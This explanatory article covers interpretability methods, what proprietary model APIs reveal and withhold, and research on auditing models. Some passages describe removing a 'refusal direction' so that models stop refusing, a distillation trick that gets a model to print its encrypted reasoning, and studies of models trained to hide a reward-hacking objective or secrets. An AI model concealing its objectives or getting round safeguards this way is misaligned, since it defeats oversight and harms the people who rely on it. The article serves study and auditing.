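# Why users of proprietary model APIs cannot do mechanistic interpretability, and what they can monitor instead

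## What mechanistic interpretability needs from a model

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out the procedure a trained neural network has learned for producing its outputs, roughly as a programmer might reconstruct a program from its compiled binary. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), an early attempt to do this for language models, made that comparison. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) later gave a working definition of success, under which a person understands a network's decisions if knowing its mechanisms lets them predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or do something else practical, such as control it more precisely.

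Mechanistic interpretability uses numbers inside the network. The company that holds a proprietary language model and runs it on its own servers (the model owner) has all of these numbers. Most people who build on such a model are API customers, whose software sends requests to the owner's application programming interface (API) and gets back replies that are mostly text. Many of them now run agents, programs in which the model edits files, calls other software and sends messages with little supervision, so it is reasonable for them to want to see inside the model. Whether they can depends on which numbers each method uses and whose computer holds them.

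### One token through a transformer

Almost every large language model today is a transformer, a type of neural network that treats text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, is a convenient example because it is open-weight, meaning anyone can download it and inspect all of it. *VASAE* (2026), a paper on naming the internal features of language models, gives the model's dimensions as 32 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens.

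Suppose the prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in". The model looks each token up in its embedding matrix, a table with one row of 4,096 numbers for every token in the vocabulary, and the row for "in" becomes the starting vector at the last position. That vector then goes through the 32 layers. A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, which is the only way that anything about a tower can reach the position of "in". A feed-forward block then works on whatever the vector at that position now contains. Each part adds its result to the vector:

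vector after the layer = vector before + attention output + feed-forward output

Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far, and later layers read from it what earlier ones added.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by another table, the unembedding matrix, to get 128,256 scores called logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, giving probabilities that sum to one. The serving software uses these probabilities to draw a token, most likely "Paris", and appends it to the text. The model then starts over for the next token. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the equations in full, including the normalisation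 that precedes each block.

The numbers in these matrices are the model's weights. Training sets them, and they stay the same for every prompt. Llama-3.1-8B has about 8 billion weights. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, reports 116.8 billion for gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025. Activations are the vectors that the network computes for a particular prompt. A gradient is a set of derivatives that measure how much a chosen output, such as the logit for "Paris", would change if numbers earlier in the computation changed slightly. Generating text doesn't require gradients, so computing them takes a separate backward pass through the network.

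Had Meta offered the same model only through an API, the quantities would divide like this:

| Quantity | Size in Llama-3.1-8B | Does it leave the owner's servers? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | about 8 billion numbers | No |
| Residual-stream vector | 4,096 numbers per token, after each of 32 layers | No |
| Gradients | one number for each number they refer to | No, and answering a request does not produce them |
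| Logits | 128,256 per token | Not as a full list; some owners return logprobs, the logarithms of the probabilities, for the chosen token and a few alternatives |
| Sampled token | one of 128,256 | Yes, as text, unless it belongs to reasoning that the owner keeps back |

Counting the embedding and the state after each layer, the residual stream consists of 33 vectors at every token position, or about 135,000 numbers. The customer receives only one token, which 17 bits are enough to record. Many different vectors lead to the same token, so nobody can recover the vector from the token.

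Even the complete list of logits would not be enough for mechanistic interpretability, because some of what the residual stream holds never shows up in the final logits. In 2020 the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to the vector at an intermediate layer, as if the model stopped there, to see which tokens score highest at that point. *What do your logits know?* (2026) cites experiments in which these intermediate readings contained facts that the model had been explicitly told not to reveal.

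### Methods that read the vector

The linear probe is the simplest of the methods, and model owners already run it in their products. An engineer picks a layer, feeds the model a set of texts with labels (say, harmful and harmless requests), and records the activation vector *h* for each. Then the engineer fits a list of weights *w* and a single number *b* so that the score

w·h + b

comes out positive for harmful requests and negative for harmless ones. With vectors of three numbers the whole thing fits on a napkin. Let w = (1, 0.5, 1) and b = −1. A request that produces h = (0.5, −1, 2) scores 0.5 − 0.5 + 2 − 1 = 1, and the probe flags it. Another that produces h = (0.2, −1, 0.4) scores 0.2 − 0.5 + 0.4 − 1 = −0.9 and passes. In Llama-3.1-8B the sum has 4,096 terms instead of three, and an owner who worries about false alarms can set the cut-off above zero.

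Probes need little extra computation because the model already computes *h* to answer. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and passed only the uncertain cases to a full language model. The combination made fewer errors than the language model alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, and the work contributed to probes that Google now runs on live Gemini traffic. However, probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. According to *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026), Anthropic runs probes across many of its products to detect instructions that attackers have planted in the text tools return to an agent. The same study tested such probes on six open models and found that, with standard training, they flagged most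 of the harmless look-alikes.

An API customer has the texts and labels and can do the arithmetic, but cannot apply the formula without *h*. The customer can train a classifier on the words of the prompt, which is a sensible filter, but it would give the same score whichever model received the prompt. For detecting harmful requests, the customer may lose little by relying on the words alone. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes clearly outperformed a words-only baseline on prompts built to defeat keyword matching. On an independent set of prompts, much of that advantage disappeared, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign requests that merely sounded harmful.

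A probe finds a concept that somebody has already thought of. Researchers use sparse autoencoders when they want the concepts to come out of the data. Single neurons are poor units for this, since most of them respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is that the network stores more concepts than its vectors have dimensions, with each concept as a direction that few inputs use. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to recover those directions. Its first half turns *h* into a longer list *f* of feature values, nearly all of them zero, and its second half rebuilds *h* as a weighted sum of learned directions. Training minimises

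‖h − rebuilt h‖² + α × (sum of the values in f)

where the first term penalises bad reconstructions, the second penalises the use of many features at once, and α sets the exchange rate between them. Afterwards a person, or another language model, looks at the texts that switch a feature on and gives it a name.

This takes a lot of vectors. The *VASAE* experiments on Llama-3.1-8B used 20,000 training sequences of up to 128 tokens, or at most 2.6 million token positions, and extracted the activations with nnsight, a tool for recording a running model's internal values. Each position has 4,096 numbers, so a single layer produces up to about 10 billion. API replies contain none of them. A customer might ask the model which ideas it drew on, but *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that language models' justifications tend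 not to match how they reached their answers.

### Methods that change the vector

An accurate probe shows that some information is present in the activations. Ferrando and colleagues stress that this is not evidence that the model uses the information for its predictions. Researchers intervene in the model to test whether it does.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines activation patching as overwriting some activations during one run of a model with activations saved from another. *PatchLens* (2026) gives an example. The researcher first runs "The Eiffel Tower is in", which gives "Paris", and saves the activations. The second run, "The Colosseum is in", gives "Rome". The third run repeats the Colosseum prompt but replaces the vector at one layer and position with the one saved from the Eiffel run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that vector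 held enough information to distinguish the two landmarks. If it stays at "Rome", that information is elsewhere. A single swap tests only one location, so researchers repeat it across layers and positions, which takes 192 patched runs for a six-token prompt in a 32-layer model. They usually measure the shift in logits or probabilities, because a swap can reduce the top word's lead without changing the answer.

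An API customer can do the first two runs, which are ordinary requests, but not the third. A request consists of tokens, which only determine which rows of the embedding matrix enter the model. Every later vector follows from those rows and the weights, and the API has no field for "use this vector at layer 14". Replacing "Colosseum" with "Eiffel Tower" in the prompt changes the computation at all 32 layers together, so the resulting change in the answer cannot be traced to a particular part of the model.

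Steering needs the same power to write, for a different purpose. The researcher finds a direction *u* in the residual stream that goes with some property, often by taking the average vector over one set of prompts and subtracting the average over another, and then adds a multiple of it while the model generates text:

h ← h + αu

Ferrando and colleagues describe experiments in which a negative multiple of a sentiment direction was enough to reverse the text's sentiment. In other work, researchers found a "refusal direction" by comparing harmful with harmless instructions, and removing it from the output of every component made safety-trained models stop refusing. The customer's nearest equivalent is to add a line such as "be cheerful" to the prompt, which changes only the model's input. This may well work, but it doesn't show the customer what inside the model made the difference.

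Gradient attribution estimates which words of the prompt an answer depended on. The researcher runs a forward pass on the prompt, picks the logit for "Paris", and runs a backward pass to get that logit's derivative with respect to each token's embedding. The length of each derivative is that token's score. Gradients also speed up patching: one approximation replaces a sweep of swaps with two forward passes and one backward pass. API customers can't do any of this. They don't have the embeddings, and they can't estimate a derivative by changing an embedding slightly, because the API accepts only whole tokens.

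A customer without access to gradients can still estimate which words mattered by deleting a word, sending the prompt again, and seeing how the answer changes, or how its logprob changes if the owner returns one. Ferrando and colleagues treat this as an attribution method in its own right. It takes at least one request per deleted word, and a prompt with a missing word can trigger behaviour that a normal prompt would not. Gradient methods have flaws too. Integrated gradients, a popular refinement, is provably unreliable at predicting what the model would do with a changed input. The customer therefore loses less than one might expect when asking which words mattered, but still cannot find out which layers mattered or what they did.

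Even full access to a model does not let researchers explain it completely. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers inserted a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features into GPT-4, its language modelling fell to the level of a model trained with 10% of the compute, so the features had left out much of the information GPT-4 uses. Such features also do not explain how the weights produce the activations, and often no small set of them matches the concept a user cares about.

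### Degrees of access

Casper and colleagues took their terms for access from security and software testing. With black-box access, a person can design inputs, send them to the model and analyse the outputs. Grey-box access adds limited information about the model's inner workings, such as token probabilities or some activations. White-box access is full access to the model, including its weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to fine-tune it (train it further). They added "de facto white-box" access, which lets an outsider run any analysis on the model through an interface but not copy the weights. What they call outside-the-box access is independent of the other kinds and covers training data, source code, documentation, deployment details and the owner's internal test results.

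Casper and colleagues' table of techniques lists mechanistic interpretability as possible only with white-box or de facto white-box access, although their definition of grey-box access includes some activations. The table's example of grey-box information is sampling probabilities, which a probe cannot use. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), which Casper co-wrote, classes viewing activations as grey-box access and changing them as white-box access. By that standard, a probe or a sparse autoencoder needs only grey-box access that includes activations, while patching, steering and gradients need white-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a discussion of AI auditing, counts the training procedure and source code as part of white-box access. Because definitions vary, anyone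 who reads that an audit was "white-box" should check what the auditors could access.

The model owner has white-box access and all the information outside the box. A team that downloads an open-weight model and hosts it also has white-box access and can run every method above, but it knows only as much about the training as the developer has published. *LLMs4All* notes that one such model, gpt-oss-120b, runs on a single GPU with 80 GB of memory. A team that calls an open-weight model through another company's API sees only what the API returns.

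External evaluators, who test a model by agreement with its owner, could in principle have any level of access. Charnock and colleagues find that they often have only black-box access, sometimes along with the model's raw reasoning, the full text it generates before its answer. Casper and colleagues think this is too little for a rigorous audit. They describe ways to give auditors more access while the weights stay on the owner's servers, through a research API or in a secure room on the owner's premises.

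API customers have black-box access, with limited grey-box access where the model's owner returns logprobs. Their outside-the-box access is limited to public documents. Some owners also let customers fine-tune a model through the API; Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's service for GPT-3.5. Fine-tuning changes the weights, but the modified model runs on the owner's servers, and the customer still sees its text output, not its weights.

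## What proprietary APIs return, what they withhold, and why

The reference page *GPT-6 Astra* lists fine-tuning as unsupported for the flagship model OpenAI released in September 2026. The model doesn't return logprobs either, so a team that builds an agent on it has only black-box access. The team still receives a fairly detailed record of the agent's actions.

### One step of an agent

Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide to how the company's Claude models reason before they answer, gives the example of an agent that has to find out why a login test fails after an hour of uptime. Partway through the task, the API returns three items. The first is a block of reasoning, which is empty apart from a long encrypted string. The second is a note from the model, which has found that the code never refreshes an expired token and is about to edit the file auth.py. The third is the edit itself, with the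 name of a tool, the path of the file and its new contents. (The customer in this example has turned on a setting that shows such notes. By default the second item would be empty too.)

To edit the file, the model generates a request, and the customer's harness (the software that calls the model, runs its tools and sends back the results) makes the change. Customers see every call to their own tools in full because their software carries it out. When the model's owner runs the tools, customers depend on the owner's record of the calls. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), the company began a public beta in September of an Agents API in which OpenAI also runs the harness, and in October it added a way to retrieve the messages and tool calls of a single turn.

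Replies also include the reason generation stopped. OpenAI marks an unfinished reply as incomplete and gives the cause, such as a token limit or a content filter. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* describes a stop reason of "refusal", with a category, for requests that the company's safety classifiers decline. Customers can have another model take over after a refusal, so logs need to record which model wrote each reply. Error codes cover failures outside the model. Since September 2026, OpenAI has used different codes for customer traffic that rises too fast and for a temporarily overloaded model, so a team can tell its own mistakes from OpenAI's outages.

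Some of what the APIs return is easy to misread. On newer OpenAI models, a customer can change the reasoning effort (how much the model thinks) mid-conversation, but replies still report the original setting, according to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models. If a customer switches Claude's reasoning on or off between a tool call and its result, Anthropic's API turns reasoning off for that request without returning an error. A harness that logs its own settings with each reply avoids both problems.

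The table shows what the two companies' documentation said in November 2026.

| Signal | OpenAI, November 2026 | Anthropic, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Output text | Yes | Yes, but several recent models return their notes between tool calls only as summaries |
| Tool calls | Yes, with arguments | Yes, with arguments |
| Stop reasons and errors | Yes, with a cause for incomplete replies | Yes, with a category for refusals |
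| Token usage | Yes, with a separate count of reasoning tokens | Yes; the output count includes hidden reasoning |
| Logprobs | Not on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol; apparently on GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna with reasoning off; not stated for GPT-6.2 | No option documented |
| Reasoning summaries | On request, where the model supports them | On request; recent models omit them by default |
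| Raw reasoning | No; encrypted copy only | No; encrypted copy only |
| Sampling controls | On the GPT-6 models, only with reasoning off; not stated for GPT-6.2 | Not on recent models |
| Activations | No | No |

Google's 2025 documentation for its Gemini API described a similar arrangement. Customers could request a summary of the model's thoughts, but they paid for the full thoughts, which Google did not return. They had more control in other ways, since they could set the temperature and, on some models, request logprobs. Google has released several models since then, so these details may be out of date.

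### Logprobs and sampling controls

Suppose only two tokens are possible next, with logits of 2 and 1. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, whose logprobs are −0.31 and −1.31. If the API returns logprobs, the customer can see that the first token was likely but not certain. Without them, the customer sees only the first token and can't tell whether its probability was 0.73 or 0.9999.

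Sampling controls change how the serving software draws from those probabilities. The temperature *T* divides every logit *z* before the softmax:

probability of token i = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

At a temperature of 0.5, the two logits become 4 and 2, and the first token's probability rises to 0.88. At temperatures close to zero, the model almost always picks the top token. A second control, top_p, drops unlikely tokens by sampling only from the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. A low temperature is useful for testing prompts because, when the answer changes, customers can be more confident that the prompt caused it.

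GPT-6 Astra does not support logprobs or custom values of temperature and top_p, according to OpenAI's entry for its release on 3 September 2026, which gives no reason. For the wider family, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells customers to remove all of these parameters unless the reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6.1 Sol, like Astra, doesn't accept "none", so its customers can't use them at all. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do accept it, and the guide implies, but doesn't explicitly say, that logprobs work on those three models with reasoning off.

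It is less clear whether customers can get logprobs from GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI announced in November. According to OpenAI's reasoning guide, neither model accepts "none", so neither returns logprobs if the rule for GPT-6 still applies, but the guide doesn't address this. The empty list of logprobs in its sample reply doesn't settle the question, because the sample request didn't ask for any.

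This rule makes it hard to use logprobs to monitor agents, which mostly run with reasoning on because it makes them better at long tasks. A customer who turns reasoning off to get logprobs is measuring how the model behaves without it, and the results may be a poor guide to the agent's behavior in production.

Anthropic says that every model from Claude Opus 4.7 onwards returns an error if a request sets temperature, top_p or top_k (which limits the draw to the *k* most likely tokens) to a non-default value, whether or not the model reasons. The default top_p is 0.99, so even setting it to 1 fails. The API version dated 21 October 2026 rejects requests that include any of these parameters, even at their default values, on every model.

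Anthropic has also removed two ways of controlling how a reply begins. Claude 4.6 and later models reject prefilling, in which the customer writes the opening of the model's answer and the model continues from there. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and several related models reject requests that force the model to call a particular tool. Both methods were useful for everyday tasks, such as getting an answer in a fixed format, and for experiments. Anthropic recommends substitutes for forced tool calls. With prefilling, a tester could write the first half of a sentence and see how the model finished it, which was the closest an API customer came to intervening in the model's computation.

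### Reasoning that only the owner can read

Models often add to their raw reasoning between tool calls, and this reasoning can be far longer than the answer. OpenAI says it ranges from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem. OpenAI charges for these tokens as output and reports their exact number through its API, but does not show them. Anthropic also charges for the full reasoning, and according to its guide, no display setting returns the raw text.

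The customer often still has an encrypted copy of the model's reasoning. An agent makes many separate requests, and the model needs its earlier reasoning to continue after a tool call. OpenAI can keep that reasoning on its servers. For customers who don't allow OpenAI to store their data, the API encrypts the reasoning and includes it in the reply. The harness saves the encrypted text and sends it back with the tool's result, and OpenAI's servers decrypt it for the model. Anthropic puts an encrypted copy in the "signature" field of every reasoning block. If the agent later deletes the wrong database, the team investigating will have the agent's reasoning in its own logs but won't be able to read it.

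Hidden reasoning can also affect a conversation many turns later. OpenAI's older models dropped reasoning from earlier turns, but starting with the GPT-5.6 family, released in July 2026, its models reuse it by default. Recent Claude models keep it too. A customer who asks why an agent did something at turn twelve may therefore need the reasoning from turn three, which nobody outside the company that owns the model has seen.

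Both companies offer summaries in place of the raw text. An OpenAI customer has to request them and, for the latest models, may first have to verify its organisation. OpenAI's guide includes an example in which a model is asked for the capital of France. According to the summary, the model finds the question straightforward, considers adding a hint of the city's charm and decides to keep the answer direct. The summary is readable and plausible, but the customer can't check it against the raw text.

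Anthropic's guide gives more detail about how its summaries are produced. A different model writes them, and the model that did the reasoning does not receive them. On Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier models, the API returns a summary by default, which covers the first few lines of reasoning in more detail. From Claude Opus 4.7 onwards, the default is "omitted", which leaves the block empty unless the customer requests a summary. When Anthropic's safety systems redact part of the reasoning, the customer receives a block of encrypted data instead of a readable summary.

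Customers might try to get round this by telling the model to write out its reasoning in the answer. Anthropic warns that on six recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, the API may refuse such a request under the category "reasoning_extraction", and advises customers to read the summaries instead. OpenAI's prompting advice for GPT-6 Astra includes a narrower request that avoids the problem. If the agent stops because of an instruction in one of its files, the customer can have it name the file and quote the instruction. A person can then check that the instruction is in the file, although this doesn't prove that it caused the agent to stop.

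### The text between tool calls

Agents also write short remarks as they work, such as "Let me check that file next". Older models returned these as ordinary output, and people who read agent logs relied on them to follow the agent's work. Starting with Claude Fable 5, the server summarises this text and returns it as a reasoning block, according to *Adaptive thinking* in the user guide for Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service through which Amazon sells access to Claude. Customers cannot opt in or out. Reasoning blocks are empty by default, so a customer who doesn't change the setting sees none of these remarks.

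The change applies only once the conversation contains a tool result, so it doesn't affect what the model writes before its first tool call. Final answers are also unaffected, and short remarks may get through without a summary. AWS cautions that asking for summaries doesn't guarantee them, because some models accept the setting and return no reasoning text. A log of one run can therefore mix the model's own words with another model's paraphrases, and have no reasoning text in some places.

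Anthropic calls these remarks progress updates and describes them as notes for the person watching the agent. In August 2026 it introduced a beta setting that shows the updates while keeping the reasoning hidden. With the older "summarized" setting, the API returns both updates and reasoning as text, and the customer can't tell them apart. Even with the new setting, the customer pays for the full update but sees only a summary, usually a sentence or two. The models also write fewer updates at higher effort and in long chains of tool calls, where someone monitoring an agent would probably want more.

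Calls to the customer's own tools don't have this weakness, because the tools would stop working if the model's owner summarised the arguments.

### How access narrowed

OpenAI's chat API began returning logprobs in December 2023. The older text-completion API had offered them for years, and many developers missed them when they moved to chat models. Hidden text was hardly an issue then, because when a customer asked a model to think step by step, the steps were part of the answer.

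In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which reasoned in a separate text that the company withheld. ChatGPT users saw a summary of this text, while API customers got only its token count until OpenAI added summaries to the API the following year. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, returned its reasoning in full, but the company switched to summaries with the Claude 4 models that May.

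In 2026 both companies tightened access further. Anthropic made empty reasoning blocks the default and then stopped returning the original remarks between tool calls. On 31 August it started checking that customers hadn't altered a conversation before sending encrypted reasoning back. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra without logprobs. In November OpenAI added checks for altered conversations to its API with GPT-6.2.

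Over the same period, customers gained other kinds of information. OpenAI added optional moderation scores for a model's input and output in June, a breakdown of usage by API key in August and clearer error codes in September. These help a team run a service and limit misuse by its users, but they reveal very little about how the model arrived at an answer.

### The owners' reasons

Both companies say they withhold reasoning partly to prevent copying. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, and a stronger model's reasoning is especially good training material because it shows each step of a solution. When OpenAI announced o1, it listed competitive advantage among its reasons for hiding the reasoning. It now describes removing encrypted reasoning from certain requests as "one of our safeguards against distillation".

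Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, which explains the checks the company introduced in August, gives the fullest account. It describes illicit distillation as an industrial activity that can involve thousands of fake accounts, and says that encryption alone did not stop it. The server has to decrypt the reasoning for the model to use it, so a customer could send back a genuine encrypted block, rewrite the messages before it, and get Claude to print the contents in its answer. The API now compares the system prompt, tools and messages with the ones that produced the block. If they differ, it returns an error, or drops the block if the customer has chosen that option.

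Anthropic applies the check to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. On Claude Fable 5.1 and the three 5.5 models, it applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026, because the company sees the most distillation-related abuse among new accounts. Distillation is a real attack, and this explanation is more specific than most companies give. But Anthropic doesn't publish figures on how much copying the check has prevented, so outsiders can't judge whether the benefit justifies the inconvenience.

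Anthropic also cites misuse as a reason for withholding Claude's reasoning, and ties it to copying. A model trained on that reasoning could pick up Claude's abilities without the safeguards against uses such as cyberattacks and weapons development. On this view, secrecy benefits the public as well as Anthropic's shareholders. The argument is stronger for the most capable models, which are roughly the ones subject to the strictest rules. More people would find it persuasive if the policy did not also protect the company's market position.

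Anthropic also points out that reasoning can contain private information. People who share a transcript can't see what is in its encrypted blocks, so they might reveal more than they realise. On Anthropic's newest models, a block works only in the account that created it or in a linked one. The privacy risk is a good reason to tie reasoning to an account, but a weak reason to hide the text from the account's owner, who supplied most of the private information.

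In the o1 announcement, OpenAI gave a different kind of reason for hiding the model's reasoning. It wanted to read the reasoning for signs of trouble, such as an intention to manipulate the user. The model had to be free to write what it "thought", so OpenAI didn't want to train the reasoning to follow its content policies. It also didn't want to show users the unvetted text that resulted. This argument makes sense for a consumer app, but less for a business customer that would sign a waiver to get the text. Hiding the reasoning also means that only OpenAI can check it for signs of trouble.

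Anthropic says it leaves out the summary by default because the answer starts to appear sooner if the server doesn't have to stream a summary first. It gives no reason for removing the sampling controls, and OpenAI's changelog includes no explanation for logprobs either. One reason may be to make copying harder, since a list of probabilities gives a distiller more to train on than a single token does. Another may be security, because logits can reveal something about a model's internals.

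The concern about copying would apply much more strongly to activations, which run to many thousands of numbers per token. An owner that encrypts its model's reasoning for fear of copying is unlikely to give the underlying activations to any paying customer.

### What customers object to

Customers pay for reasoning tokens they can't read. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $40 per million output tokens. A reply with 30,000 tokens of reasoning and 500 tokens of answer would cost $1.22 in output, $1.20 of it for the hidden reasoning. On Claude Fable 5.1, at $50 per million, the same reasoning would cost $1.50. Customers can't independently count the tokens or tell whether the model used them to work on the problem or repeated itself.

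If a model reaches the customer's token limit while it is still reasoning, OpenAI charges for the input and the hidden reasoning, and the customer gets no answer. OpenAI suggests that customers leave room for at least 25,000 tokens when starting out. Customers can't turn off reasoning to avoid the expense of hidden reasoning with GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or the Claude Fable models.

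Few buyers of computing see everything they pay for, though, and a customer can still compare the total cost of a finished task across models. OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra on a test of multistep professional work at less than a third of the cost. If that holds up on a customer's own tasks, the unreadable tokens were good value. Reasoning kept from earlier turns counts again as input, but Anthropic charges $0.25 per million tokens for cached input on Claude Fable 5.1, so carrying those 30,000 tokens through another turn costs less than a cent.

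The loss of information is a harder objection to answer. As soon as OpenAI announced o1, Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about building with language models, objected that hiding how a model had worked through a prompt was a big step backwards for developers. A team whose agent misreads an instruction wants to know which words misled it. The summary may help, but a different model wrote it, and it may omit the detail the team needs.

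The checks on altered conversations also interfere with a useful experiment. If an agent reads a web page and then sends an email it shouldn't have, a tester could check whether the page caused this by rewinding the conversation, replacing the page with a harmless one and letting the agent continue. This is a rough text version of activation patching. On GPT-6.2, however, rewriting an earlier tool result causes the API to drop the encrypted reasoning that follows it. The Claude models with the check return an error, or drop the reasoning if the customer has chosen that option. If the reasoning is dropped, the tester can't tell whether a change in the agent's behavior came from the new page or the missing reasoning.

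The tester can partly work around this by rerunning the original conversation without its reasoning as a comparison, or by starting both versions from scratch many times. Deleting a whole item without editing the others doesn't by itself trigger OpenAI's check. Each of these approaches takes more requests and tests something slightly different from what happened.

The same checks also affect ordinary products. Anthropic acknowledges that some harnesses have legitimate reasons to alter earlier messages, such as shortening old turns to save space, inserting reminders or changing the available tools partway through. It provides replacements for some of these techniques. If customers let the API drop the reasoning, the model may generate many more tokens, presumably because it has to redo that reasoning.

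Finally, encrypted reasoning makes it harder to switch models. OpenAI's models can reuse reasoning only within the same family, and not after a switch to a less capable model in that family. Among Claude models, only Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 can read the reasoning those two produce. A team that moves a long-running agent to a competitor's model can take the messages, tool calls and results, but not the reasoning it paid for.

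## The view that outsiders need the internals, and the audits that test it

An API customer can send a model as many test prompts as the budget allows and grade the answers. Casper and colleagues (2024) found that outside audits of the leading proprietary models had mostly worked the same way. They argue that such tests can't support a rigorous audit, however many prompts they include. They base this argument on earlier research and did no audit of their own. Since then, several groups have produced some direct evidence by planting secrets in models and measuring how often auditors find them with and without access to the internals.

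### The case against testing outputs alone

The argument starts from the number of possible inputs. Llama-3.1-8B's vocabulary allows about 10^51 different ten-token prompts, and an agent's context may be thousands of times longer, so testers have to guess which inputs matter. If a model fails on one request in 10,000, a tester who draws 1,000 requests at random from real traffic has about a 90% chance of missing the failure (0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.90). With 30,000 requests, the chance falls to about 5%.

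That calculation assumes that the test requests resemble the ones that cause the failure. If a model misbehaves only when a certain phrase appears, more tests without that phrase won't reveal the problem. Casper and colleagues cite jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) and backdoors (behaviour that a hidden trigger switches on) as failures that typical test sets have missed. An auditor can prove from outputs that a failure exists by producing one, but has to assume something about all the untried inputs to conclude that none exists.

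Outputs are also a poor guide to causes. An auditor who sees only the final reply can't study the model separately from the filters around it, although Anthropic's "refusal" stop reason now helps in some cases. Changing the input to see how the decision changes often fails to identify the cause. A model can pass statistical tests for discrimination even though its underlying reasoning is biased, and a developer who knows the tests in advance can train the model to pass them without fixing the flaw. Even when an auditor finds a problem, outputs offer little help in fixing it beyond training the model on the examples that went wrong, which may leave the cause in place.

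With internals, an auditor could use gradients to search for inputs that make the model fail, or fine-tune it to see whether it has a hidden harmful ability. Casper and colleagues also think that internals could provide evidence that a failure is absent. Their example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users, such as by adapting its answers to their politics. An auditor who sees only outputs can compare replies to conservatives and liberals and report that they look alike. An auditor with access to activations can also try to train a classifier to tell the two groups apart from the model's internal state. If this proves impossible, the model probably has no information about the user's politics to adapt its answers to, even on prompts that the auditor never tried.

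The test would rarely give such a clear result. A capable model almost certainly represents something as obvious as a stated political view whether or not it panders, so finding that representation would be little evidence of pandering. A classifier's failure would also be inconclusive, because the information may be there in a form it can't detect.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Black-box tests reflect how the system would behave in practice, work on any kind of model, and carry less risk for the owner than deeper access would. Casper and colleagues agree that such tests are useful but disagree about how much they miss.

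*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) tries to measure this. It notes that Casper and colleagues gave no concrete procedure for a white-box audit, and proposes one. The auditor makes a targeted change to the model's internals and checks whether its predictions change. This often indicated substantial bias where a standard comparison of inputs and outputs showed little. The researchers then confirmed the bias by altering the inputs in a different way. An auditor without access to the internals could therefore have found it, but would have needed to think of the right prompts.

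### Models with secrets

In 2025 Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tried a more adversarial test, which they called an auditing game. They trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means seeking high scores from the system that grades a model in training, whether or not the model deserves them. Four teams with different access then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the objective. The game showed that people can uncover a concealed objective, but with one model and four teams it is hard to separate the effect of access from skill or luck. The same people also could not play again, because by then they knew the answer.

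In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) used a simpler setup that they could repeat thousands of times. They trained three kinds of model to use a piece of knowledge while denying having it. One gives hints about a secret word but never says it. Another gives advice suited to a man or to a woman but claims not to know the user's gender. The third follows an instruction written in Base64, an encoding that makes text unreadable at a glance, but won't reveal the instruction. A smaller language model acts as the auditor and guesses the secret from one exchange and the output of one extra tool.

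In ordinary conversations, where the secret affected the answers, internals in most cases raised the auditor's success rate well above what it achieved from the text alone. The researchers gave the auditor either tokens read from a middle layer with the logit lens or descriptions of the active sparse-autoencoder features. When they repeated this with readings from the original models, before any training in secrecy, the benefit disappeared, except for a small one with Base64, which the original model could already partly decode.

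When the prompts asked about the secret directly, two methods that use no internals did best. One was prefilling the model's reply with an opening such as "My secret is:". The other was having the model write the user's next message. The idea is that a model trained to keep a secret as an assistant may not keep it when writing as someone else. Both methods succeeded more than 90% of the time with the gender and Base64 models. Almost nothing worked on the secret word until the researchers asked for it in another language, which helped noticeably.

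Access to internals still gave better results than the text alone for the gender and Base64 models, but by a smaller margin. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, in which case the secret may not be in the activations. An auditor who wants to read something from the activations should first get the model to do a task that depends on it.

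These audits were easy in one respect, because the auditor knew in advance that it was looking for a word, an instruction or a gender. Cywiński and colleagues also acknowledge that a longer conversation might have uncovered the secrets without special tools.

### AuditBench

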